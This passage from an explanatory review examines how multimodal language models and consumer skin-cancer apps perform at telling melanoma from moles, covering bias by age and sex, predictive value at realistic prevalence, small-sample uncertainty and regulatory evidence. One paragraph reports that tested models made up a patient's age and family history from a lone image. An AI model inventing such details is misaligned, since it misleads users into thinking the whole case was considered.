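Fitzpatrick types are also an imperfect standard. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* explains that the scale was meant to predict burning and tanning, originally in white patients, and that it matches measured skin color poorly. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* compared it with the Monk scale, on which a person matches skin to colored tiles, and found that the Monk scale better captured differences in an AI's melanoma scores. A study that groups patients by Fitzpatrick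 type could therefore underestimate how much a model's performance depends on skin color.

### Age and sex

Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.6 on 972 HAM10000 images. The prompt offered three choices: melanoma, nevus or benign keratosis. The table shows how well each model separated melanoma from the two benign diagnoses. The specificities are approximate because they were calculated from the published sensitivities and F1 scores.

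| Group | Melanoma images | ChatGPT-4 sensitivity | ChatGPT-4 specificity | LLaVA sensitivity | LLaVA specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 24 | 79.2% | 61% | 20.8% | 81% |
| 40 to 59 | 119 | 76.5% | 55% | 36.1% | 86% |
| 60 and over | 192 | 73.4% | 57% | 41.1% | 91% |
| Female | 128 | 74.2% | 56% | 34.4% | 87% |
| Male | 207 | 75.4% | 57% | 40.1% | 88% |

The team concluded that ChatGPT-4 was generally unbiased by age and sex, and LLaVA by age. The conclusion about LLaVA is doubtful. The model detected 5 of the 24 melanomas (21%) in people under 40, compared with 79 of 192 (41%) in people aged 60 and over, and it raised false alarms more often in the younger group. Its Youden index was about 0.02 in people under 40, no better than guessing, and 0.33 in the oldest group. The team did not count the difference in sensitivity as bias because it was not statistically significant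 (P = 0.136), but with only 24 melanomas in one group, the test could easily miss a real difference.

ChatGPT-4's results look more even, but a sizable gap could still be hidden in them. Its sensitivity was about 6 points higher in people under 40 than in people aged 60 and over. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

ChatGPT-4's sensitivity was 0.792 (p₁) on 24 melanomas in the younger group and 0.734 (p₂) on 192 in the older group. The margin of error on the difference is 17 points, so its true sensitivity in the younger group could be anywhere from 12 points lower to 23 points higher than in the older group. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of melanomas in the younger group, so testing more older patients would barely reduce it. The true margin may be wider because HAM10000 includes several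 pictures of some lesions.

A study that could reliably detect smaller gaps would need many more melanomas. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a difference between sensitivities of 75% and 65% in two skin-tone groups, a study needs about 325 melanomas in each group (80% power, two-sided 5% significance level). MILK10k is too small for this comparison because its two darkest skin-tone classes contain only 111 lesions of any kind.

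The one bias the team found in LLaVA is also uncertain. LLaVA correctly identified 50.3% of the nevi in female patients and 58.8% in male patients, with a published P value of 0.005. A standard test on those counts gives a P value of about 0.14. The discrepancy may come from how the team treated the 70 nevi for which LLaVA gave no usable answer.

### Equal accuracy can be poor accuracy

Wan and colleagues also tested a program that chose among the three diagnoses at random. It was right 33.4% of the time and passed every fairness test, because random answers are equally inaccurate for every group.

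Swin-B, an image classifier that the team trained on other HAM10000 images, failed one of those fairness tests because it recognized only 79.5% of nevi (harmless moles) in people under 40, compared with 92.7% in people aged 40 to 59. ChatGPT-4 passed, with 46.6% and 47.9%. Across all three diagnoses, Swin-B was right at least 76.9% of the time in every age group, while ChatGPT-4 never exceeded 50.9%. Swin-B's figures may be somewhat too high because the team split the collection by image, so some test lesions could also have appeared in training. Even so, Swin-B would probably have been better than ChatGPT-4 for younger patients with nevi, despite failing the test.

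## What does a benchmark score say about patients in a clinic?

A benchmark score describes how a model did on one set of pictures, and it can be a very poor predictor of how the model will do with patients. In Sattler's test, about 54% of GPT-4o's melanoma calls on HAM10000 images were correct. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity on 10,000 lesions, including 100 melanomas, about 1.2% of its melanoma calls would be correct. The lower prevalence of melanoma accounts for the entire drop. Clinics also differ from test sets in other ways, some of which would make the model do better with patients than its score suggests.

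### Positive predictive value in 10,000 lesions

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged lesions that are melanoma:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all lesions that are melanomas and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are benign and get flagged. The table calculates this fraction for 100 melanomas and 9,900 benign lesions, using GPT-4o's results from *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* and the other two models' results from *AI in Dermato-Oncology*.

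| Model | Melanomas caught | Benign lesions flagged | Flagged lesions that are melanoma | Cleared lesions that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 8,078 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 | 3,425 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 0 | 100% | 0.8% |

Picking lesions at random would give a PPV of 1%, so a melanoma answer from GPT-4o adds very little information. A benign answer is more informative because it lowers the chance of melanoma from 1% to 0.2%, but GPT-4o calls fewer than one lesion in five benign. A benign answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowers the chance only to about 0.85%, and the model would give that answer to 85 of the 100 patients with melanoma. More than 99% of its benign answers would be right, but calling every lesion benign would also be right 99% of the time.

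Balanced test sets therefore inflate PPV, and with it the F1 score. They can either overstate or understate accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each 57.7% accurate on their balanced sets. On the 10,000 lesions, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall to 19% and Gemini's would rise to 99%, even though Gemini would miss most of the melanomas.

### How common melanoma is where people ask

The 1% in this example is realistic for people who refer themselves. *Dermatological cancer screening* describes a Norwegian pharmacy service in which staff scanned customers' moles and a specialist read the images remotely. The service did 25,836 scans on 15,777 people from 2010 to 2014, and reported melanoma in 1%. This figure comes from the scans, so it may include suspected melanomas that a biopsy later ruled out.

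Melanoma may be even rarer among spots that people point out during routine screening. HealthDay's *Dermatologist performed skin cancer screening has low melanoma detection rate* (2026) covers 3,127 skin examinations of University of Miami employees and their spouses. Of the spots that worried patients, 1.2% were malignant and another 0.5% were in situ cancers. Basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas made up nearly all the malignant findings across the program, so the melanomas were probably among the in situ lesions. If so, roughly 0.5% or less of the worrying spots were melanomas.

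Melanomas make up a larger share of lesions once doctors have set aside the plainly harmless ones. Walter, Morris and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of adding a diagnostic aid to best practice*, studied pigmented lesions that staff at 15 English general practices could not immediately diagnose as benign. Of the 1,573 lesions, 36 (2.3%) were melanomas. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2024) reports a higher rate, 21 of 253 (8.3%), among lesions that doctors at 36 Swedish primary care centers chose because they suspected the lesions might be melanoma.

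| Setting | Prevalence of melanoma | PPV, GPT-4o | PPV, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| Swedish primary care | 8.3% | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| English general practice | 2.3% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Norwegian pharmacies | 1% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Spots that worried Miami employees | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

A test with a low PPV can still be useful. The Swedish trial used a purpose-built phone app that reads dermoscopic images. At its best, the app had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 84.5%, which gives a PPV of about 36% in that trial but only 6% at a prevalence of 1%. Any test for a rare disease will raise mostly false alarms unless its specificity is extremely high. Its usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises for each melanoma it finds, and whether someone could do better without it.

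The English trial allows a rough comparison with clinicians, who referred 411 of the 1,573 lesions to specialists, including 35 of the 36 melanomas. At the sensitivity and specificity it had on HAM10000, GPT-4o would also have caught about 35 melanomas, but it would have flagged about 1,254 other lesions, compared with the clinicians' 376. The clinicians had advantages, because they had trained for the trial and could examine the patient, and about half of the lesions were also assessed with a scanner. Experts checked most of the unreferred lesions from photographs and notes, so they may have missed a melanoma. Still, GPT-4o would need a far higher specificity in general practice than it had on HAM10000 to match the clinicians.

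### How little 26 or 50 lesions can show

All of these sums treat the published sensitivity and specificity as exact, though many come from a few dozen lesions. In *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images*, GPT-5's first diagnosis was melanoma for 23 of the 50 melanomas from the ISIC Archive, or 46%. One can calculate a 95% interval with Wilson's formula, which works better on small samples than the simple margin of error:

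limits = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of lesions, and z is 1.96. For 23 of 50, the limits are 33% and 60%, so GPT-5 might miss anywhere from two in five melanomas to two in three.

The simple formula fails completely when a model makes no mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared all 26 nevi in the April 2026 test, so p is 1, p(1 − p) is 0, and the simple margin of error is zero. That would mean 26 nevi had proved that the model never raises a false alarm. Wilson's lower limit in this case simplifies to

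lower limit = n / (n + z²) = 26 / (26 + 3.84) = 87.1%

A specificity of 87.1% means false alarms on 12.9% of benign lesions, or 1,277 of the 9,900 in the example. Gemini's PPV would then be about 1.2%, the same as GPT-4o's, instead of 100%. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 1% by this method would require a model to classify 381 nevi as benign without an error.

Choosing the best result from several small tests biases the score upward, even though a small sample alone doesn't. If three equally good models each classify 52 lesions, one will usually come out ahead by luck, and its score will probably be too high. Claude Opus 4.7's three-lesion lead in the April test could easily be due to this kind of luck. The model's sensitivity of 61.5% has a 95% interval from about 43% to 78%.

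Researchers have a good reason to use balanced sets despite the prevalence problem. At a prevalence of 1%, they would need about 5,000 lesions to find 50 melanomas. Studies in clinics also struggle to find enough melanomas. The app in the Swedish trial caught 20 of 21, but the confidence interval runs from 77% to 99%, so its true sensitivity could be well below the 95.2% reported in the abstract.

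### Which lesions get into the test

A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on the lesions it is tested on. A test set full of biopsied moles lowers specificity, because most of those moles looked worrying to a doctor.

*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* gives some idea of how much case selection can affect a score. Across 1,204 pigmented lesions, the app SkinVision had a specificity of 82.9% when researchers compared it with the combined judgment of dermatologists and two other imaging systems. On the 61 lesions with histopathology, its specificity was 60.0%, which is consistent with 33 of 55 benign lesions classified correctly. The reference standard also changed, from expert and machine opinion to pathology, so case selection may not explain the whole gap. Sensitivity changed more, rising from 41.3% to 83.3%, but the second figure is consistent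 with the app detecting 5 of only 6 melanomas.

A purpose-built network can also have low specificity on such lesions. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, tested one on patients who had already agreed to a biopsy to exclude melanoma. They set its threshold in advance to catch 95% of melanomas. It caught 92 of 95 (96.8%) but ruled out melanoma in only 190 of the 508 other lesions (37.4%). GPT-4o had the same sensitivity on HAM10000 and half the specificity, even though many of the benign lesions there had looked too harmless to biopsy. The difficulty of the cases is therefore a weak explanation for GPT-4o's false alarms on HAM10000, but a better one for those in the April 2026 test, where many of the nevi were atypical.

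A model might do much better on ordinary moles. GPT-4o's best published specificity for melanoma is 79.4%, with a sensitivity of 90.6%, on hospital photographs. At those rates, it would catch 91 melanomas among the 10,000 lesions and flag 2,039 benign ones, for a PPV of about 4%. That is more than three times the PPV from its HAM10000 figures, but about 96% of its melanoma answers would still be false alarms.

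Selection affects sensitivity in the opposite direction. If doctors collect only lesions they suspect, the test leaves out the melanomas that nobody suspected, which are probably the hardest to recognize. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 studies that followed patients in clinics. Nine of them included only suspicious, melanocytic (arising from pigment cells) or pigmented lesions. The reviewers conclude that this probably overstated sensitivity and understated specificity.

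In their review, the sensitivity of CNNs for melanoma in real patients ranged from 16.4% to 100%, and their specificity from 37.4% to 98.3%. Differences between patients don't explain all of this variation, because in one study two networks assessed the same 55 melanomas, and one found 28 while the other found 9. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues note that networks trained on larger and more varied collections did better in practice, and that tests on existing image collections often overestimate performance.

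At home, the patient makes the selection. In *Patients poorly recognize lesions of concern that are malignant melanomas*, doctors examined people's whole skin and biopsied suspicious lesions from 260 of them. They found 83 melanomas, and only 21.7% of these, or 18, had worried the patient. Someone who photographs only worrying moles would leave out the other 65. Even if GPT-4o caught 96.8% of the melanomas in the photographs, it would find only about 21% of all the melanomas in this group:

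share found = share photographed × sensitivity = 0.217 × 0.968 = 0.21

People who attend a skin check may differ from people who consult a chatbot, and some chatbot users would photograph moles that don't worry them. But improving the model can't help detect melanomas that nobody photographs.

Test sets also leave out many kinds of lesion, which usually inflates the score. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of such apps. In a study limited to melanocytic lesions, an early version of SkinVision rated 73% of melanomas as high risk. In another study that included lesions without pigment, it gave that rating to only 26% of the malignant or premalignant ones. The two percentages measure different things, because the second covers other cancers and precancers as well as melanoma. But the app was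 designed for pigmented lesions, and real users would not know to photograph only those.

### Clean pictures and phone photographs

Curated images are usually in focus, well lit and centered on one lesion, so they are easier to classify than many pictures patients would take. Models would therefore probably be less accurate on pictures taken at home than their scores on curated images suggest. GPT-4.1's lower accuracy on Yale's hospital photographs supports this, although those patients also had diseases that were harder to diagnose.

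The app studies did little to test this directly. In seven of the nine, researchers rather than the intended users took the photographs. Some made as many as ten attempts to get a usable picture. Even so, in one study the app could not assess 90 of 199 lesions (45%), and the researchers left those lesions out of the analysis.

Leaving unusable pictures out of a benchmark inflates the score if the patient gets no useful answer. If an app catches 90% of melanomas in usable pictures but can't use one melanoma picture in five, it catches 72% of all the melanomas (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). A general-purpose LLM may not reject a bad picture. MedGemma usually named a diagnosis even after researchers had covered the lesion. A study of phone photographs would therefore need to count confident answers to unusable pictures as well as refusals.

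### Images the model may have seen before

If a model's training data included a test image with its diagnosis, the model could have memorized the answer, which would inflate its score. The teams that tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both acknowledge this possibility, but neither could measure it because nobody outside the companies that built the models can search the training data.

If a model has already seen the test images, any effect on its score is most likely upward, which makes a poor result more convincing and a good one less so. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen some of the April 2026 images before, it might miss even more melanomas in new ones. A sensitivity of 95% on the same images would be harder to interpret, because it could come from skill or memory. Having seen the images without their diagnoses would probably raise the score much less than having seen both.

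Existing results suggest that overlap between training and test images is not the main reason scores differ. GPT-4o did better on Boostani's hospital images, which the team did not post with its data, than on the public HAM10000 images, whereas memorization would favor the public ones. But the two tests also used different prompts and patients, so they can't rule out a smaller effect from memorization. A cleaner test would compare scores on old public images and new unpublished ones from the same clinic, chosen by the same rules and shown with the same prompt.

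### What a single picture leaves out

A doctor can ask whether a mole has changed, feel its surface, and look at the rest of the patient's skin. Most of the melanoma tests showed the model one lesion at one point in time, with no history. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* argues that such a test may underestimate what the model could do with full information. If so, a patient who describes a mole carefully might get a better answer than a reader would expect from the benchmark score.

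There is good evidence that extra information can help. One revised version of the SkinVision app also asked users about the lesion's texture, shape, size and symptoms. In the study that Freeman and colleagues describe, adding the answers raised sensitivity from 71% to 80% and specificity from 56% to 78%, which increased the Youden index from 0.27 to 0.58. Most of the gain was in specificity, as the app gave about 16 fewer false alarms among 73 benign lesions but detected only 3 more malignant or premalignant lesions.

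Comparing a mole with the patient's other moles could also help. Doctors call a lesion that looks unlike the rest an "ugly duckling." bpacnz's *Melanoma detection* (2021), a guide for New Zealand doctors, recommends looking more closely at such lesions and notes that the comparison may be especially useful for patients with many moles. An irregular mole that looks alarming in a cropped picture can look ordinary beside twenty similar ones, while a small, plain melanoma may stand out only because the patient's other moles look different.

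Software can make this comparison if given suitable pictures. *Automatized self-supervised learning for skin lesion screening* describes a program that finds all the lesions in wide photographs of a patient and ranks them by how suspicious they look for that person. On average, its ten highest-ranked lesions included 95% of those that most experts had picked out. This measures agreement with experts, not the detection of melanoma, and the program is specialized. Still, the result shows that wide photographs contain useful information that a cropped image lacks.

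The argument is weaker for general-purpose LLMs, given their results so far. Giving GPT-4o the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location lowered its sensitivity and raised its specificity, but left its Youden index at 0.40. Those details are a small part of a medical history, and a report that a mole had changed might be much more useful. But a model has to weigh the extra information correctly, and adding it to the prompt does not guarantee that. Dermatologists who judge isolated images also lack this context, so supplying it could help them at least as much as the model.

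Models also tend to fill in missing information instead of asking for it. The April 2026 prompt required an answer in every field, including the patient's age and family history of melanoma, which nobody can reliably determine from a dermoscopic image. The models answered anyway. Because the prompt required those answers, this is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, where a model could ask for the information. But a user might take an invented history as a sign that the model had considered the whole case.

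History can make a result more informative even if the model never receives it. The formula for PPV can be rewritten in terms of odds, the chance of melanoma divided by the chance of no melanoma:

odds after a melanoma answer = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For Claude Opus 4.7, the multiplier is 0.615 / 0.346, or about 1.8. Suppose a mole's recent growth raises the chance of melanoma from 1% to 5%. If Claude then answered melanoma, the chance would rise to about 8.6%, whereas the same answer for an average mole would raise it from 1% to about 1.8%. This assumes that Claude is equally accurate on moles that have grown and moles that haven't. Most of the increase to 8.6% comes from the mole's growth, and a doctor would probably want to examine a growing mole whatever the model answered.

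A picture of one mole also doesn't show cancer elsewhere on the body. In *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists*, dermatologists found an unexpected skin cancer in 191 (4.0%) of the 4,726 patients who accepted a full skin examination after a referral for a suspicious lesion. A model could have classified every referred lesion correctly and still missed all of those cancers.

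## What should be shown before clinical or home use?

Before anyone relies on a multimodal LLM to judge moles, a trial should show that patients do better with it than without it. High accuracy on a set of pictures is not enough, because a wrong benign answer can keep a person from seeing a doctor who would have found the melanoma. The accuracy a model needs depends on who uses it, since a doctor can correct some mistakes that a person alone at home can't. No general-purpose model appears to have passed such a trial for melanoma.

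### At home, in general practice and with a dermatologist

The table gives a rough minimum for each of three uses. These are estimates, not official standards.

| Use | Costliest mistake | Who could catch it | Rough minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks a mole at home | The model calls a melanoma benign and the person stays home | Nobody, unless the person sees a doctor anyway | 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity |
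| A general practitioner (GP) decides on a referral | The model calls a melanoma benign and the GP drops the referral | The GP, then or at a later visit | 97% sensitivity, 76% specificity |
| A dermatologist wants a second reading | A benign answer talks the dermatologist out of a biopsy | The dermatologist | Flags half of the melanomas the dermatologist missed and at most 17% of the benign lesions the dermatologist cleared |

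The GP figures come from clinicians in the English general-practice trial, who raised about 11 false alarms for each melanoma they referred. They had extra training, so this is a demanding standard. A GP who uses a model only to add referrals can't miss a melanoma because of it, but will refer more harmless moles to busy clinics. The high sensitivity matters most when the GP uses the model to cancel referrals.

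For home use, the same ratio of 11 false alarms per melanoma would require a specificity of about 90%, assuming 100 melanomas among 10,000 lesions and a sensitivity of 95%. The model would then find 95 melanomas and could raise about 1,020 false alarms among the 9,900 benign lesions.

The sensitivity a home user needs depends on what the person would have done without the model. Let w be the share of people with melanoma who would have seen a doctor anyway, and h the share of those who would stay home after a benign answer. If everyone who gets a melanoma answer goes to a doctor, then

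share who see a doctor = sensitivity + (1 − sensitivity) × w × (1 − h)

Without the model, the share is w. The model therefore sends more people with melanoma to a doctor only if

sensitivity > wh / (1 − w + wh)

A pilot study described in MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* gives a rough estimate of h. Of 50 patients who wanted to see their GP about a skin lesion, half said they would stay home if an app rated it low risk. With h at 0.5, the model needs a sensitivity above 33% if half of the people with melanoma would have seen a doctor anyway, 82% if nine in ten would have, and 90% if 95% would have. A model that helps people who ignore their moles could therefore harm people who were about to call a doctor. The pilot recorded what patients said they would do, and the researchers are now studying what people actually do.

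A model used as a dermatologist's second reader needs different evidence. At the pooled sensitivity and specificity that HealthDay reported, dermatologists who saw 1,000 suspicious lesions, 100 of them melanomas, would miss about 21 melanomas and clear about 677 benign lesions. A model that flagged half of the missed melanomas would find about 11 more. To stay within 11 false alarms for each extra melanoma found, it could flag at most about 115 of the 677 benign lesions. A model's overall sensitivity doesn't measure this ability, because the model may miss the same melanomas as the dermatologist.

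The second reader can also make a doctor's decision worse. Practical Dermatology's *The State of AI in Dermatology* cites a review in which AI assistance improved clinicians' accuracy on average, but wrong assistance lowered it. It also cites research in which wrong AI advice influenced the most experienced dermatologists least. A test of a second reader should therefore count the correct decisions that doctors abandon as well as the mistakes they fix.

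### Ten apps and 193 patients

In December 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a test of ten consumer apps that use AI to look for skin cancer. The test did not include ChatGPT or Gemini, and the apps may run on ordinary image classifiers rather than multimodal LLMs. The test is still relevant to home use because people now ask chatbots for the same service.

*Diez aplicaciones de IA para detectar el cáncer de piel, a examen* (Europa Press, 2026) describes a test of ten AI apps for detecting skin cancer, using images from 193 patients with biopsied lesions at Northwestern University and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The targets were a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80% for cancers and precancers. Two apps met the sensitivity target, one met the specificity target, and none met both.

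Гоменюк (2026), in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, gives sensitivities from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificities from 0% to 80% for AI skin cancer apps. An app with zero specificity called every benign lesion suspicious. For melanoma alone, two apps had 100% sensitivity but no more than 15% specificity. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not work on the study, pointed out in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) that another app missed all 20 melanomas.

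A test on 20 melanomas can be enough to reject an app, but it is too small to approve one. By Wilson's formula, an app that misses all 20 probably detects no more than 16% of similar melanomas, while one that detects all 20 could still miss up to 16%. The specificities may be lower than a home user would see, because the test used only biopsied lesions. But if an app flags at least 85% of benign lesions, users have little reason to prefer it to making an appointment.

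A Dutch trial of SkinVision, an app built on a CNN, showed what happens after people get an answer, which accuracy tests like this one don't. Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus MC and colleagues invited about 226,000 adults with the same health insurer, and just over 19,000 agreed to take part. About half got free access to the app for a year. The researchers told the others to see their GP about any lesion that worried them.

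| Outcome after one year | With the app | Without the app |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma confirmed by histopathology | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% |
| Healthcare visits for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% |

The only statistically significant difference was that about 13 more people per 1,000 sought care for benign lesions. There was no clear increase in cancers found.

The trial doesn't prove that the app is useless. The melanoma rates correspond to roughly 25 and 29 cases in groups of about 9,500 people each, so the result is compatible with anything from about half as many melanomas with the app to about 40% more. The volunteers were also unusual. Doctors diagnosed skin cancer or precancer in 6.7% of them, compared with 2.4% of the people who had not responded to the invitation. Wakkee suggested that joining a study about skin lesions may have prompted the control group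 to get theirs checked. The number of melanomas also doesn't show whether doctors found them earlier, and earlier detection is the main reason to use such an app.

An earlier comparison by the same researchers shows why random assignment matters. They matched 18,960 people who had chosen to use the app with 56,880 who had not. The users had more diagnoses of skin cancer but also of benign growths, and Wakkee thinks some were very worried about their skin. Without the randomized trial, readers could easily have credited the app with cancers that these people would have had checked anyway.

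### What DermaSensor had to show

DermaSensor is a handheld device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in January 2024. Its tip shines light into the skin, and an algorithm classifies the pattern of light that scatters back, not a photograph. The result is either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further," and "Investigate Further" comes with a score from 1 to 10.

Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024) reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. In the main trial, DERM-SUCCESS, 30 primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. The doctors scanned each lesion without seeing the result, treated the patient as usual, and biopsied every lesion. Two to five specialist pathologists then checked each diagnosis. The table compares the device with the doctors' own judgment.

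| | DermaSensor | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 83.0% |
| Specificity | 20.7% | 54.2% |
| Youden index | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| High-risk lesions missed, of 224 | 10 | 38 |
| Benign lesions flagged, of 1,355 | About 1,075 | About 621 |

The doctors did better by the Youden index. The device flagged about 16 more benign lesions for each additional high-risk lesion it caught. The FDA still accepted the device's low specificity because it considered a missed cancer, especially a melanoma, much worse than a false alarm, and because a doctor would treat the result as only one part of the decision.

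The device and the doctors also struck different balances between sensitivity and specificity. The FDA estimated that if the doctors had been cautious enough to reach 95.5% sensitivity, their specificity would have been only 9.0%. On that comparison, the device distinguishes lesions somewhat better than the doctors do, and its low specificity partly results from a cautious threshold.

Some of the trial's targets were easy to meet. One required only that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which a test slightly better than guessing would meet. A secondary target was a sensitivity above 90%, roughly the level the FDA attributed to dermatologists. The trial's design was stronger than its targets. It used patients in ordinary practices, hid the device's results from the doctors, and confirmed every diagnosis by biopsy.

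Only 48 of the 224 high-risk lesions were melanomas or severely atypical nevi, so the maker also needed a melanoma study. *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study* (Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues, 2023) tested the device at dermatology clinics. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* reports that the study included 440 lesions from 311 patients. The device flagged 42 of 44 melanomas, with a specificity of 32.5%. The 95% interval for its sensitivity still runs from about 85% to 99%.

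Other studies measured what doctors did with the result, which a device's accuracy alone doesn't show. With the device, primary care doctors' sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4%. In what appears to be the same study, the specificity of their referrals fell from 44.2% to 32.4%, according to Practical Dermatology. The doctors probably didn't always follow the device, since their sensitivity remained below its 95.5%.

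The FDA's summary also reports that when doctors scanned the same lesions twice, a positive result was repeated 94.8% of the time, but a negative one only 46.0% of the time. A patient with a "Monitor" result could easily have received "Investigate Further" from another scan. The FDA judged this acceptable when considered with the clinical results and included it in the labeling. Chat models also give conflicting answers, so their developers should report how often a benign answer is repeated on a second try.

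The FDA authorized the device only for doctors who are not dermatologists, to use on patients aged 40 and over with lesions the doctor already finds suspicious. Doctors may not use it for screening or as the sole basis for a diagnosis. The trial left out lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, which account for a larger share of melanomas in darker skin than in lighter skin. According to the label, doctors deciding whether to refer a patient with skin type IV to VI for a suspicious pigmented lesion should rely mainly on their own concern.

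Practical Dermatology criticizes the trial for including only lesions that doctors wanted to biopsy, and for excluding crusted and ulcerated lesions, which are often cancers. White people made up 97.1% of the participants. These are serious limits on where the results apply, but no multimodal LLM has comparable evidence even for a similarly narrow range of patients and lesions.

### DERM in two English hospitals

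The closest British example is DERM, a system from Skin Analytics. MedPath's *FDA Approves DermaSensor* reports that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on treatments and technologies, recommended DERM. Much of the useful evidence comes from hospitals that were already using it.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* compares two software versions at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. The last column covers every lesion that needed a referral, including many that were not cancer.

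| Hospital and version | Melanomas detected | Sensitivity for lesions that needed a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 133 of 140 (95.0%) | 93.4% |
| Birmingham, version B | 58 of 58 (100%) | 87.4% |
| West Suffolk, version A | 32 of 33 (97.0%) | 94.9% |
| West Suffolk, version B | 18 of 18 (100%) | 89.5% |

Specificity for skin cancer rose from 40.7–49.4% with version A to 70.1–73.4% with version B, which would spare many patients an unnecessary appointment. Version B also missed none of the 76 melanomas. But it caught a smaller share of all the lesions that needed a referral, which someone monitoring only melanomas would not have noticed. The drop in Birmingham is too large to be chance, although a change in the mix of patients could have contributed.

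The hospitals have little evidence on how DERM performs on darker skin. They assessed 159 lesions in patients with skin types V and VI, and 94 of these had a final diagnosis. None of those 94 was a melanoma, so the results can't show whether DERM would detect one in these patients. DERM correctly cleared 39 of 88 benign lesions (44.3%).

The same kind of tool can have a much lower specificity when doctors have already chosen the lesions for biopsy. HealthDay's *AI-Based Medical Device Has High Accuracy for Skin Cancer* covers DERM+, apparently a version of the same system. It had a sensitivity of 93.7% for 126 melanomas, but a specificity of only 24.4% on nonmalignant lesions that doctors had biopsied. The analysis also included only the 992 of 1,074 images that had passed a quality check. A hospital therefore needs results from patients like its own to predict its workload.

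### Device law and general-purpose chatbots

Under both American and European law, whether a product is a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do. A company that marketed a chatbot for telling melanomas from moles would be selling a medical device in either place. A general assistant whose maker tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis may fall outside the device rules, even if it answers the same question about the same picture. Regulators can look at advertising as well as disclaimers, so a warning would not necessarily protect a company that promoted its assistant for checking moles.

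In the United States, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation, but not software that analyzes medical images. DermaSensor's authorization created a new category that later products can use, but the category covers only prescription devices that give a second reading to a doctor who has already found a suspicious lesion. A company that wanted to sell a mole-checking chatbot to the public would need a different route to authorization and evidence from people using it at home.

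The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body must assess these products before they are sold. The rules were looser in 2020, when Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* reported that skin cancer apps were in class 1, the same low-risk class as plasters and reading glasses.

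Neither system appears to have authorized a general-purpose chatbot to assess moles. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* notes that the versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT it tested in April 2026 were not certified decision-support devices. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, August 2025) described the DermaSensor type of device as the only tool with FDA clearance for all three common skin cancers.

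The rules have not ensured good public evidence even for products clearly meant for skin problems. A European dermatologists' task force found 420 dermatology apps in app stores, 60% of them aimed at patients (Dermatology Times, *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps*, 2026). About 12% used AI. Only 20% of the apps had links to published medical research, which included just five randomized trials (Dermatology Times, *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps*, 2026). Many of these apps only educate patients or connect them with doctors, so the 20% is not a figure for AI diagnosis. Still, people can't assume that an app in a store has passed a clinical test.

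### From a fixed version to a trial

Testing should begin with studies that put no patients at risk. Researchers first need to fix the model version, the prompt, the settings and the number of times the model answers. Otherwise each later study may test a different product, since the operating point can change as much as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A clinic would need its supplier to agree not to replace the model without notice.

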